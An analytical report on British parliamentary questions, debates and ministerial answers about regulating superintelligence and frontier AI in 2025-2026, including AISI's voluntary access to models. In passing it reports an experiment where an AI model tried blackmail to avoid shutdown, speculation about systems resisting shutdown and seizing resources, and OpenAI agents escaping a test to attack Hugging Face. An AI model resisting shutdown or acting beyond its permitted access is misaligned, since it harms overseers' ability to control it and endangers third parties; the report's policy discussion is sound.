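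This supposed ban is also somewhat accidental. Ministers themselves proposed loosening the copyright rules in December 2024. If they had done so, Narayan's legal obstacle to building superintelligence in Britain would have largely disappeared, without anyone in government deciding that superintelligence had become safe.

In his October speech Narayan was more willing to consider a law. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, adding that the government would not "look to law alone". His example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until the state created inspectors to enforce them. He concluded that governments need expert institutions and presented AISI as one.

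The example is a good one, but it supports his critics' case at least as much as his own. The first factory inspectors had legal powers, including the right to enter mills, whereas AISI has over a hundred technical experts but no right of entry. Narayan told AI companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. In 2026 that was advice, and a company could ignore it without breaking any law on frontier AI.

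### The October package and the cyber bill

Alongside the speech, the government announced a set of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They included using frontier AI to find weaknesses in government systems, building on pilots that had found and fixed more than 1,000. Ministers would also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, criticised the package for having "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

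A week later, on 19 October, the government proposed a new power through an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. The amendment's stated purpose was to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Secondary legislation means detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an act, usually with less scrutiny than a bill receives.

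Commentators disagreed about how significant the clause was. Smith thought it gave ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make developers test their models and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover developers as critical suppliers if energy companies or data centres used their models. She also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, leaving little time to examine it.

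In *Cyber security*, Miller read the clause much more narrowly, as letting the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Any reporting of near misses by companies would be voluntary. When Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

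Neither writer is neutral. Smith was arguing against the clause, and Miller's company monitors AI agents and might gain from stricter rules. Much will depend on the regulations that ministers write later. Even on Smith's reading, the clause is a poor substitute for Kyle's short bill, which would have started with the model itself. The clause would reach developers through the security of essential services, so a dangerous model that no essential service used might fall outside it.

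Lord Tarassenko tried to bring the cyber bill closer to the original plan with three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

### International principles first

By the end of November, Burnham's tone had changed sharply. A cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, probably with the help of AI tools, and AISI had written to him about the wider danger. On 30 November he read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees. AISI believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

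He responded by presenting his four principles for the Manchester summit and announcing a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. The Budget had already set aside another £500 million for AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. In its account of the hearing, 10 Downing Street promised to pass the cyber bill but did not mention an AI bill.

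MPs asked him whether he would introduce one. He indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the cyber bill did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, and that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the summit, but he gave no timetable for a British law. The next day, the political editor Shehab Khan objected that "principles are not laws" in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026).

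There is a reasonable argument for Burnham's order. The most powerful models come from other countries, and Narayan noted in October that developers increasingly release capable models openly, so no state can be "an isolated island". A British law written first might clash with the international rules that followed. Companies would also find one set of standards easier to meet than several.

But a testing duty does not depend on a treaty. Burnham's third principle is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, perhaps from inside the labs. A British act could require this of any company offering a frontier model in the UK, and ministers could adjust the details later to match whatever the G20 agreed. It would also deal with a weakness raised at the hearing by Liam Byrne, one of the committee chairs, who said that Anthropic had recently redacted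 much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister replied that his conversations with the labs had persuaded him that some people in the industry now wanted governments to step in. That makes company resistance a weaker reason to wait than it was in 2025.

The United States is still a difficulty because the G20 works by consensus, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as the Associated Press reported. Burnham is willing to disagree with him in public. But if British legislation has to wait for principles that the whole G20 accepts, an American refusal could delay it for as long as Burnham is prepared to wait. A bill that followed the Manchester summit would have at most about 20 months to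 pass both Houses before this parliament ends.

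## Questions to ministers and the answers they gave

In November 2026, MPs and peers asked Burnham when the promised AI law would arrive, a question they had been asking for more than a year. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, asked on 21 July 2025 when ministers would publish their consultation and when a bill would follow, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. He asked again in almost the same words on 17 November that year. The minister replied that the government did "not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary Sessions" and could not confirm the timing of "any such Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

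Holmes asked about AI legislation in general. Other members asked specifically about superintelligence, and a few asked what the government would do to regulate it.

### Written questions and a standard reply

Web searches found three written questions from 2025 that name superintelligence, and none from 2024 or 2026. There may be more, because search engines cover parliamentary records patchily. Only a full search of Parliament's own database could give reliable counts for each year, so these figures can't be used to tell whether interest rose or fell. Three questions are also too few for the share asked by signatories to mean much.

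A search for "superintelligence" misses questions that raise the same worry in other words. In December 2025 an MP asked about "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", a phrase that Lord Hunt later attributed to the head of MI5. In early 2026 MPs asked about safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) and asked how DSIT defined loss of control.

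Two of the three questions came from Conservative peers. Baroness Eaton asked in October 2025 whether the government had assessed what superintelligent AI might do to national security, and Lord Robathan asked in December for its assessment of the risks. Neither peer asked for a law, but an MP came closer on 26 November, asking how DSIT would make sure that developments in superintelligence were monitored and "appropriate regulation is applied".

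Narayan answered the MP on 3 December, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He accepted that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and said AISI would gather evidence on serious security risks, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons and autonomous systems that escape control. He did not mention regulation, but said the government remained committed to "further steps, where required".

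Ministers were working from a standard text. Its main sentences were already in Parallel Parliament's copy of the reply to Eaton on 7 November, which said the UK "needs" to be prepared for new risks. Narayan's answer had "the UK need to be prepared", and the replies to Robathan's question on 17 December and to the AGI question on 21 January used the same wording. Departments often reuse text to keep their answers consistent. As a result, members who asked a new question mostly got confirmation that the position had not changed.

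### The Lords questions of January and February 2026

Oral questions are harder to answer from a template because other members can follow up. On 26 January 2026 Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had "to regulate the development of superintelligent AI". Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a DSIT minister, began more sceptically than the written answers had, saying there was still debate about how to define superintelligence and "whether it is achievable", according to the Parallel Parliament transcript. She added that AISI would look out for emerging risks and that existing regulators would use its findings.

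Hunt quoted AISI's warning that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". He said the companies building superintelligence did not know what would happen and faced no barriers. But he ended by urging ministers to talk to other countries about safety controls, which made it easy for Lloyd to agree that international collaboration was critical.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, read out the manifesto promise and asked how ministers could claim to take superintelligence seriously when they had not published even a consultation in 18 months. Lloyd repeated that the government did not speculate about future sessions, and said she would keep peers informed "should and when" it brought forward a consultation "ahead of any potential legislation". That wording made even the consultation conditional, whereas a year earlier the government had said it would consult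 in due course.

Lord Browne asked Lloyd to assure the House that existing regulatory structures were adequate. She did not do so, but said that regulators needed the right skills and capacity and that the government was helping them. Browne also argued that a lack of regulation can impede innovation when businesses expect tighter rules later, and pointed out that AI developers had asked for more control.

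The most original suggestion came from Baroness Harding, a Conservative, who wanted a commission on superintelligence like Mary Warnock's inquiry into human embryology. The government asked Warnock, a philosopher, to consider the ethics of embryology in 1982, before much of the science was possible. Harding proposed the commission because she feared that AISI was only working out what the technology does, not what it should do. Lloyd replied by praising AISI's research. Warnock's inquiry is a useful precedent for the campaign because Parliament drew on it for the 1990 act that regulates embryo research, but her committee understood the procedures it was considering much better than anyone understands superintelligence.

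Eight days after Hunt's question, Baroness Berger asked when the government thought superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect the UK. Lord Leong, a government whip, said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Berger took this to mean that superintelligence was only a couple of years away. Leong had not said that, but he had given a possible date for something Lloyd would not say was achievable.

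Berger then called for independent testing before and after release, and asked when regulation would come. "We will legislate where necessary," Leong said, adding that ministers would do so carefully, without stifling innovation or making Britain less competitive. In the meantime, he said, existing regulation enforced what he called the SPACE framework. Lord Holmes followed up with a written question, reproduced in his *Artificial Intelligence*, asking which document set out the framework and what ministers had done to implement it.

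Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbencher, asked if Britain might copy a California law, a much lighter measure than a ban. He said it requires frontier developers to publish a report, including an assessment of catastrophic risks, before releasing a model. Leong said the government was doing a lot but had to do more, then talked about AI skills and support for small businesses. He did not address the proposal.

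Some peers were happy with the government's approach. Lord Ranger, a Conservative who co-founded a business AI group, welcomed the government's proportionate regulation. He said most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and he was more concerned that small British AI companies could not win government contracts.

### After the King's Speech

MPs questioned Narayan on 20 May 2026, a week after the King's Speech left out the AI bill. One MP asked him to replace AISI's voluntary commitments with enforceable, internationally agreed standards, citing warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks comparable to nuclear or biological threats. Narayan did not dispute the comparison. He listed existing rules on the use of AI and mentioned the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which gave ministers powers to bring unregulated chatbots under requirements on illegal content. According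 to Westminster Brief, he said there were also "some voluntary requirements on top of that", although companies can drop these commitments.

Anneliese Dodds, the former minister who had signed the campaign statement, said that AISI's analysis of models before release had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Narayan replied that many of those instances were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. When the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?", he told her that ministers had delivered 75% of their AI opportunities action plan, a programme for growth.

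The Lords returned to the subject on 16 July, around the time Burnham took over. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the first questioner said AISI had no power to compel companies and accused the government of a "wait and see" attitude. The minister said the government would "legislate where we need to" and preferred rules specific to each context. A peer who declared an advisory role at the law firm DLA Piper, almost certainly Clement-Jones, asked if Britain would follow Australia in adopting mandatory AI standards. The minister talked about investment, training and the many uses of AI.

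Another peer asked whether the new Prime Minister knew about and supported leaving most AI regulation to existing regulators. The minister responded to his points about regulators' resources but did not answer this question. She was asked last whether an AI bill would bring clarity and consistency, and said the government would look for gaps in the law and "act if we need to".

### The government's case for waiting

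Ministers rarely give their whole argument in one answer, but taken together their answers make a reasonable case. AI is a general-purpose technology, so the harm a model can do depends largely on who uses it and why. The same model might help a chemist look for a drug and a teacher plan lessons. The medicines regulator already knows how to assess medical devices, and the Information Commissioner's Office knows data protection. A single law for every use of AI would either be vague or duplicate their rules. Clear rules from a regulator that knows the sector may also help businesses adopt AI faster, as a written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* argues.

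AISI is meant to cover dangers that do not fall clearly within any one sector. Leong told peers in February that AISI had run more than 30 tests on frontier models in the previous couple of months, looking for abilities such as copying themselves and deceiving people. Ministers say they want that evidence before they decide what to require. This makes practical sense because models change quickly, and a threshold or test that Parliament writes into law might cover the wrong systems a year later.

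The case against Britain legislating alone is even stronger, since companies might release models there later or invest elsewhere. Viscount Camrose, who supports the campaign, accepted part of this in January when he said regulation of superintelligence would have to be global because developers could do the research almost anywhere.

Ministers also say they legislate when they find a gap. Their new powers over chatbots are a fair example. Their other usual example, the Online Safety Act, is weaker because the previous government passed it.

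Lloyd's answer is a good argument against a single law for all AI, but Labour did not promise such a law and the campaign statement does not ask for one. Lloyd said that the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated at the point of use, which leaves a small minority. Labour's manifesto promise was about a handful of companies making the most powerful models. The government could leave AI in hospitals, schools and banks to existing regulators and still require those companies to submit their models for testing.

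As the Grok case helps to show, existing law can deal with someone who creates an illegal image, even if only after the harm is done. It is much less useful when a model causes damage before anyone uses it as a product. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. No hospital, school or bank was using them, so no sector regulator was responsible for supervising the test.

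### What happens when a company says no

The questioners mainly reply that AISI needs companies' consent to do its work. In May, Narayan told MPs that AISI was one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic over its Mythos model. By September, the Financial Times was reporting that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI.

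Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions. Burnham agreed that AI posed "risks to our national security" but said it could also provide solutions. He said giving Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table had "lifted the level of the conversation" in government, and invited MPs from all parties to join in. In the exchange as quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, he did not say how AISI would get the model. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week.

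AISI regained access to American models in October after Narayan lobbied for it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Ministers can fairly call this a diplomatic success, but access now requires consent from Washington as well as from the company. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the cross-party MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access as one of ten gaps.

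The government's position is somewhat circular. Ministers say they will legislate when the evidence shows a need, but they rely on AISI for much of that evidence, and the companies a law would regulate can decide whether AISI sees their models. A company with a safe model has good reason to cooperate, but the government most needs access to the models that companies would rather not show it.

AISI still learned enough from voluntary testing to worry the Prime Minister. Its letter of 29 November said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. So ministers knew at least the general direction of the technology, but the warning also made it harder to argue that they should wait for more evidence before requiring companies to cooperate.

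### How the answer changed

The table compares what ministers said about the technology with what they said about a law.

| Date | Who answered | On the technology | On a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Narayan | Superintelligence is a possibility to take seriously | Further steps "where required" |
| 26 January 2026 | Lloyd | Experts debate "whether it is achievable" | No speculation about future sessions |
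| 3 February 2026 | Leong | Some experts think AI could exceed human abilities by 2030 | Legislation "where necessary" |
| 20 May 2026 | Narayan | Did not dispute a comparison with nuclear and biological threats | "Ongoing conversations on further policy" |
| 16 July 2026 | Lords minister | AI is transformative and brings risks | Legislation "where we need to" |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham | AI that improves itself has come "a lot closer" | International principles first |

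Ministers' descriptions of the danger changed far more than their answers about legislation. In his October speech, Narayan talked about crossing "the threshold into the age of superintelligence", nine months after Lloyd had questioned whether it was possible. Speeches allow more drama than parliamentary answers, but Narayan was just as direct in December, when Times Radio asked him about the possibility of human extinction. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he said, according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. His remedy was to build more of the technology in Britain, so that the country would depend less on foreign companies.

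Ministers' promises about legislation weakened until the summer. In November 2025 they would not discuss the timing of a bill, by January 2026 they spoke of "potential" legislation, and in July they said they would act "if" they needed to. In the four main exchanges between January and July, no minister said what evidence would make a law on frontier developers necessary.

Burnham was more open about the need for intervention. He told the Liaison Committee that he had picked up comments pointing to "a change in our posture" on AI, according to the transcript Byrne published. 10 Downing Street said that before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion.

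The government's reason for not having a bill had therefore changed. Under Starmer, ministers said they would legislate if they found a need that existing regulators could not meet. Burnham accepted that governments needed to control how companies develop AI, but wanted to agree the principles internationally first. He conceded more than Lloyd or Leong had to any questioner, though the government still had not answered Holmes's question about when it would publish its consultation.

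## Debates on superintelligence in the Lords and Commons

The House of Lords debated the risks of advanced AI on 24 July 2023, about a year before Labour took power. Viscount Camrose, then the Conservative AI minister, defended his government's decision not to legislate. In a white paper that March, ministers had set out five principles, including safety and fairness, and asked existing regulators to apply them without a new law. They expected to place a legal duty on regulators later, but proposed none for the companies building frontier models.

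Camrose later signed ControlAI's campaign statement. Labour won an election after promising binding regulation, but then adopted a position close to the one Camrose had defended. When peers held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, Labour ministers told them that existing regulators should deal with most AI. Camrose, now in opposition, had changed his position less than his signature might suggest. He spoke about definitions and global standards and did not ask for a British law.

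### The two January debates

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first debate on 8 January in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber and never holds divisions. He asked how the government would keep advanced AI safe and controllable, given the warning from the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, about autonomous systems that might escape human control. Twelve peers spoke before Lord Leong replied for the government, and the debate lasted 52 minutes (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

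Three weeks later Lord Hunt asked in the chamber what plans ministers had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Ten peers spoke, with about four minutes each, before Baroness Lloyd replied (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, said it would take "a superhuman effort" to be intelligent about the subject in that time. Fairfax and Hunt both thanked ControlAI for its support.

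| | 8 January | 29 January |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers before the minister | 12 | 10 |
| Signatories of the campaign statement | At least 3 | At least 2 |
| Asked for UK legislation | 7 | 3 |
| Asked for an international ban or moratorium | 1 | 5 |
| Asked for neither | 5 | 3 |

One speaker in each debate asked for both a law and an international agreement and is counted in both rows. The signatories in the first debate were Baroness Foster, Lord Goldsmith and Camrose, and those in the second were Hunt and Foster.

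Peers rarely word their requests as precisely as a bill, so sorting the requests takes some judgement. The seven on 8 January include Baroness Kidron, who asked for more power for AISI, and Goldsmith, who wanted a prohibition on superintelligence but did not say whether by statute or treaty. Without these two, the count is five. Some peers who asked for neither a statute nor a treaty were still unhappy with the government. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, complained that it had stalled on the binding regulation it promised, and Baroness Browning wanted to know the timescale for that regulation.

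Only 20 peers chose to speak across the two debates. There was no vote, so nobody can tell how the rest would have voted. Speakers also did not have to commit to a particular text, so Colgrain could criticise the delay without saying what the law should contain.

The debates give a fuller account of people's reasons than a signature or a one-sentence question does. The debate on 29 January showed a disagreement that the campaign's growing list of names had not shown. Five speakers backed a moratorium, and the other five either opposed one or doubted that it could work, although most of those five took the danger seriously.

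Supporters sometimes blurred this distinction. Goldsmith urged ministers to join the many parliamentarians, some of them present, who had called for a prohibition. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, said more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's UK campaign. He listed licences for advanced AI and a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence among the campaign's proposals, but the statement those parliamentarians signed asks for neither.

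### The case that AI could escape control

On 8 January, Fairfax asked the government to say publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He thought there might be only five years to act. Baroness Cass, a paediatrician, agreed with almost everything he said but feared there was less time.

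Speakers relied heavily on warnings from the people who build AI. "If the AI executives are worried, I am worried," Cass said. Goldsmith quoted the chief executive of Anthropic as saying that researchers understand perhaps 3% of how the systems work. Baroness Ritchie, a Labour peer, cited an Anthropic scientist's fear that humans could lose control once AI could improve itself unaided.

Executives can gain from making their products sound powerful, so their warnings need support from people with less at stake. The speakers also cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible and who do not run companies that sell frontier models.

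Three peers mentioned an experiment in which an AI system tried blackmail to avoid being switched off. Anthropic's researchers had invented the situation and deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself, so the experiment shows that a model can behave like this, but not how often one would in ordinary use.

Foster, a former First Minister of Northern Ireland, said that developers grow modern AI systems rather than assemble them piece by piece, so even they do not understand what they have made. On 29 January, Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, described two dangers. A system might design better versions of itself faster than people could intervene, or it might learn that acquiring resources and resisting shutdown helped it achieve its goals. He cited estimates of a 5% to 20% chance of existential catastrophe and said that even 1% would be unthinkable in aviation.

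Clement-Jones argued against the government's policy of regulating AI where people use it. A regulator can check how a hospital uses a diagnostic tool, but it could not control the use of a system more intelligent than itself. If he is right, the rules have to apply while companies are developing the system. This is probably the best answer anyone gave to the ministers' usual case, but it assumes that the system would be hard to control as well as intelligent.

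Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI, and that more and more experts thought large language models would never reach it without some kind of physical body. She worried about dependence on AI that could fail. A power cut in Berlin had just left 45,000 households and four hospitals without electricity, some of them for days. She pointed to a trial in Northumberland that uses AI to predict flash floods, which would be no help without power and data, or if someone had corrupted the data. People might trust the prediction anyway because it came from a computer.

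Kidron made a related point about dependence on American companies. She thought AI would evade control because people had built systems in which "no one is responsible", not because it suddenly became clever. Both women were describing existing problems that a ban on superintelligence would not solve.

Even if Bennett is right about superintelligence, she could still have reason to support controls on developers. Six months after she spoke, OpenAI agents escaped the company's control and broke into Hugging Face, although they were not superintelligent.

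### Embryo research as a model

On 8 January, Baroness Harding proposed a commission like Mary Warnock's, an idea she later repeated at oral questions. Warnock's committee sat from 1982 to 1984 and recommended a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory. Harding said that scientists at the time could keep them alive for only a couple of days, yet the rule had lasted 40 years.

Hunt took up the idea three weeks later. He said Warnock had helped set a global standard "long before" the science was possible and that clear rules had become a competitive advantage for British researchers.

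Hunt's history is only partly right. The first baby conceived by IVF was born in 1978, four years before the committee began, so Warnock was responding to a technology that already worked. Scientists could not yet keep an embryo growing for two weeks, and did not come close until 2016, so the limit restricted researchers very little for three decades. A ban on superintelligence would be a much greater burden on companies that are already spending heavily to build it.

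The 14-day rule is also easy to check, because an inspector can count the days. AI has no equally clear test. The usual candidate is the amount of computing used to train a model, which regulators could measure, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. The British limit on embryo research also worked whatever other countries did, because an embryo kept for 20 days abroad was no danger to anyone in Britain. A superintelligent system built abroad might be a danger to people in Britain.

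Timing is another problem, because Parliament did not put the 14-day limit into law until 1990, eight years after the inquiry began. In 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for the principle of Enoch Powell's private member's bill to stop embryo research, but opponents then talked it out. In the meantime, medical bodies ran a voluntary licensing scheme. On the same timetable, a commission appointed in 2026 would report in 2028 and lead to an act in 2034. In the forecasts that Leong cited, human-level AI could arrive as early as 2030.

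A commission could still be useful. It could work faster than Warnock did, and ministers could pass a narrower law on testing in the meantime. The 1990 act also supports the campaign's case for binding regulation, because it replaced the voluntary scheme with a statutory regulator and criminal penalties.

The proposal also had unusually broad support. Hunt wanted a moratorium and Tarassenko thought one would be unenforceable, but both liked the idea of following Warnock. Tarassenko suggested that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI research, could help run the inquiry. Clement-Jones recalled that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier, but that the government of the day had not adopted it.

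### Whether a treaty could work

Hunt accepted that this was a bad time to propose international agreements, but he argued that countries had reached them in times just as bad. He cited a nuclear treaty in the 1980s, when the Cold War threatened annihilation, and the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s, which more than 98% of countries have ratified. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

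Both treaties were successes, but they had advantages that a treaty on superintelligence would lack. Hunt was presumably thinking of the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. It needed only two governments to agree, and their inspectors could count the missiles, but the United States still left it in 2019. The chemical weapons treaty has its own inspectors, but Syria's forces used chemical weapons after Syria joined in 2013. Both treaties dealt with existing weapons whose effects everyone understood.

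Clement-Jones was wrong to say that every country had signed the Montreal Protocol within two years, since universal ratification took until 2009. The protocol may still be the best of the three comparisons. Governments agreed to it in response to a scientific warning, before most of the harm had happened, and manufacturers could switch to other chemicals. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence similarly argue that companies could concentrate on specialised AI. Specialised AI would be a less attractive substitute, however, because the companies expect general systems to be worth far more.

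Lord Markham, a former Conservative health minister, made the fullest case against a moratorium. He accepted that AI systems might pursue goals different from ours and that serious people put the risk at around 10%. But he said regulation works only if everyone in the world follows it. He noted that North Korea had built nuclear weapons even though they need uranium enrichment and the resources of a state, and other countries can see the work. He thought superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide. Since whoever built it first would probably take everything, he argued, a moratorium that bound only the West might hand victory to North Korea or al-Qaeda. He preferred heavy investment in testing models and in a "kill switch", which Britain could then offer to the world.

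Markham was almost certainly wrong about the resources, at least for now. Goldsmith had explained why on 8 January, when he described bottlenecks in the supply chain. The most advanced AI needs specialised chips, which manufacturers make with scarce machines and developers install in enormous data centres. If even Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, as Narayan later claimed, al-Qaeda could not build it from scratch. A more realistic worry is that a hostile state would steal a finished model or adapt one released openly, which limits on data centres would not prevent.

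Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, not the British or Western one that Markham argued against. Markham could reply that an international moratorium becomes one-sided as soon as somebody cheats, which makes verification the central problem. Foster called for "verifiable commitments" from the main AI powers but did not explain how to verify them. Goldsmith's bottlenecks offer a possible method, because inspectors can find chips and data centres far more easily than software.

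The argument about a race depends on whether the winner could control the superintelligence it built. Markham assumed the first country to develop it would benefit. Hunt thought countries would risk losing control of their own military systems and infrastructure, so none had an interest in winning. Governments that agreed with Hunt would have a selfish reason to keep to a treaty, while those that agreed with Markham would be tempted to cheat.

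Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, considered a moratorium "highly desirable" but did not think it was possible in the short term. She said the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president, and would probably obstruct others who tried. His dismissal of guardrails that September suggests she was right about him. In the meantime, she wanted Britain to require AI researchers to tell the government what they were working on, and companies to report and audit their use of AI. Britain could introduce both measures without American agreement and before anyone had agreed on a definition of superintelligence.

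### Definitions and lost benefits

Camrose's first requirement was a shared international definition of artificial general intelligence, because governments and companies use the term to mean very different things. He warned that without one, regulation would always lag behind what the technology could do.

Tarassenko offered a definition from Google DeepMind, which ranks AI on five levels, from level 1, about as capable as an unskilled person, to level 5, which outperforms everyone. DeepMind also separates narrow systems, built for one task, from general ones. Its AlphaFold program has already reached level 5 at predicting the shapes of proteins, but Tarassenko said general AI was still at level 1. A law that banned AI better than all humans at any task would therefore ban a tool that biologists already use. Legislators can avoid this by limiting a ban to general systems, but they would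 still need a test for when a system had reached level 5, or preferably for when it was about to.

Camrose's request could become a reason to wait indefinitely, because companies with different products have little incentive to agree on a definition. The Warnock committee faced a similar difficulty when people disagreed deeply about when an embryo acquires moral status, and it chose a workable limit without settling the question. Tarassenko also saw no need to wait. He wanted ministers to consult on regulating general AI at level 2, which he expected the next generation of frontier models to reach, and to consider legally requiring companies to open their models to AISI.

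Lord Patel, a crossbencher and former obstetrician, worried that a moratorium could hold back the benefits of AI. He said scientists now need to work out how proteins cause and prevent disease, and will need AI to do it quickly. He saw similar benefits for energy and climate change. He recommended working with countries that already regulate AI, such as South Korea and Australia, and setting British limits that allowed innovation.

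Patel's best example, protein folding, comes from narrow AI, which the moratorium's supporters do not want to stop. His argument is stronger if general systems turn out to be much better than specialised ones at medical research, because a long moratorium could then lead to avoidable deaths. Nobody in the debate tried to compare those deaths with the risk of catastrophe.

Colgrain thought that delay was also bad for growth. He said that companies were preparing for rules that might be strict, but that ministers would not tell them what to expect. Clement-Jones argued that people would be slow to adopt AI unless they trusted somebody to control it. On this view, a clear law could help business if companies could comply with it. A ban on superintelligence would be clear, but it would end the main project of several of the companies it applied to.

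Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, asked who would enforce any new rules. He doubted whether Ofcom, the communications regulator, could meet its existing duties under the Online Safety Act, let alone supervise superintelligence. Ofcom works through codes of conduct, which take a long time to write and often attract legal challenges. It also belongs to a forum where four regulators discuss digital issues, but the forum has no statutory powers and cannot make its members work together. Stevenson opposed any attempt to suppress superintelligence, but his criticism weakens the government's position more than Hunt's, because ministers were relying on existing regulators.

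### What Leong and Lloyd left unanswered

Leong said on 8 January that AI had become relevant to national security and that the government must keep it within human control. As evidence that the government was acting, he mainly cited AISI, which was testing frontier models and distributing up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI reliable. He thought that acting without a shared scientific understanding could mean doing too little about the threats or restricting innovation too much.

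Clement-Jones interrupted Leong to ask if regulating AI only where people use it gave developers "a free pass". Leong replied that the government could intervene at several levels, including infrastructure, data and the models themselves, and was still trying to find out which was best. He later said that, in his personal view, one bill covering everything would be very difficult because it might miss something. Labour's manifesto promise, however, did not require such a bill.

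On 29 January, Lloyd relied on much of the same material. She described the work of several regulators and again declined to speculate about legislation. On international action, she pointed to the ten-member network, including the United States and the EU, through which AISI coordinates work on testing. She also cited the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first international treaty on the subject. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it lets countries exempt their national security activities and wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

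Hunt had asked about plans for a moratorium, but Lloyd's reply did not mention one. Presumably there were no plans, but she did not say so or explain why the government opposed the idea. She also did not answer Stevenson, who had asked her to confirm that ministers would not suppress superintelligence. She did not tell Tarassenko when a consultation would begin or whether AISI might gain legal powers.

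On 8 January, Leong also did not respond to Fairfax's proposed ban, Harding's commission or Goldsmith's suggestion that data centres might need emergency shutdown mechanisms. He had 13 minutes to answer twelve speeches, so he was bound to miss something, but he used some of that time to describe the government's plans for AI skills training and scholarships. He had promised to write to peers about anything he missed and to place a copy in the parliamentary library.

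Neither minister mentioned extinction, although Fairfax and Foster had each asked the government to acknowledge the risk. That reluctance had gone by December 2026, when Narayan spoke about his own fears.

### Debates in the Commons

MPs debated AI safety on 10 December 2025, before either Lords debate, in Westminster Hall rather than the main Commons chamber. Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley, opened the debate on the motion that the House "has considered AI safety", according to Parallel Parliament (2025). He said AI had real benefits, already visible in science, medicine and industry, but also real risks. Westminster Brief records that he thanked two members of PauseAI for helping him prepare and urged other MPs to read the group's briefing. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful models and, like ControlAI, has helped parliamentarians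 with this subject.

The Backbench Business Committee, which allocates much of the Commons time reserved for backbenchers, also approved a Westminster Hall debate. This was probably not Mohamed's debate, which took place on a Wednesday. The committee's debates are usually on Thursdays, and MPs usually win Wednesday slots in a ballot.

The committee provided time in the main chamber for a debate on 19 November 2026, led by Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed the campaign statement. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the first in the chamber on regulating advanced AI. The debate may have been postponed from 26 October. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced a similar one for that date, and Lake could hardly have called the November debate the first if the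 October one had gone ahead.

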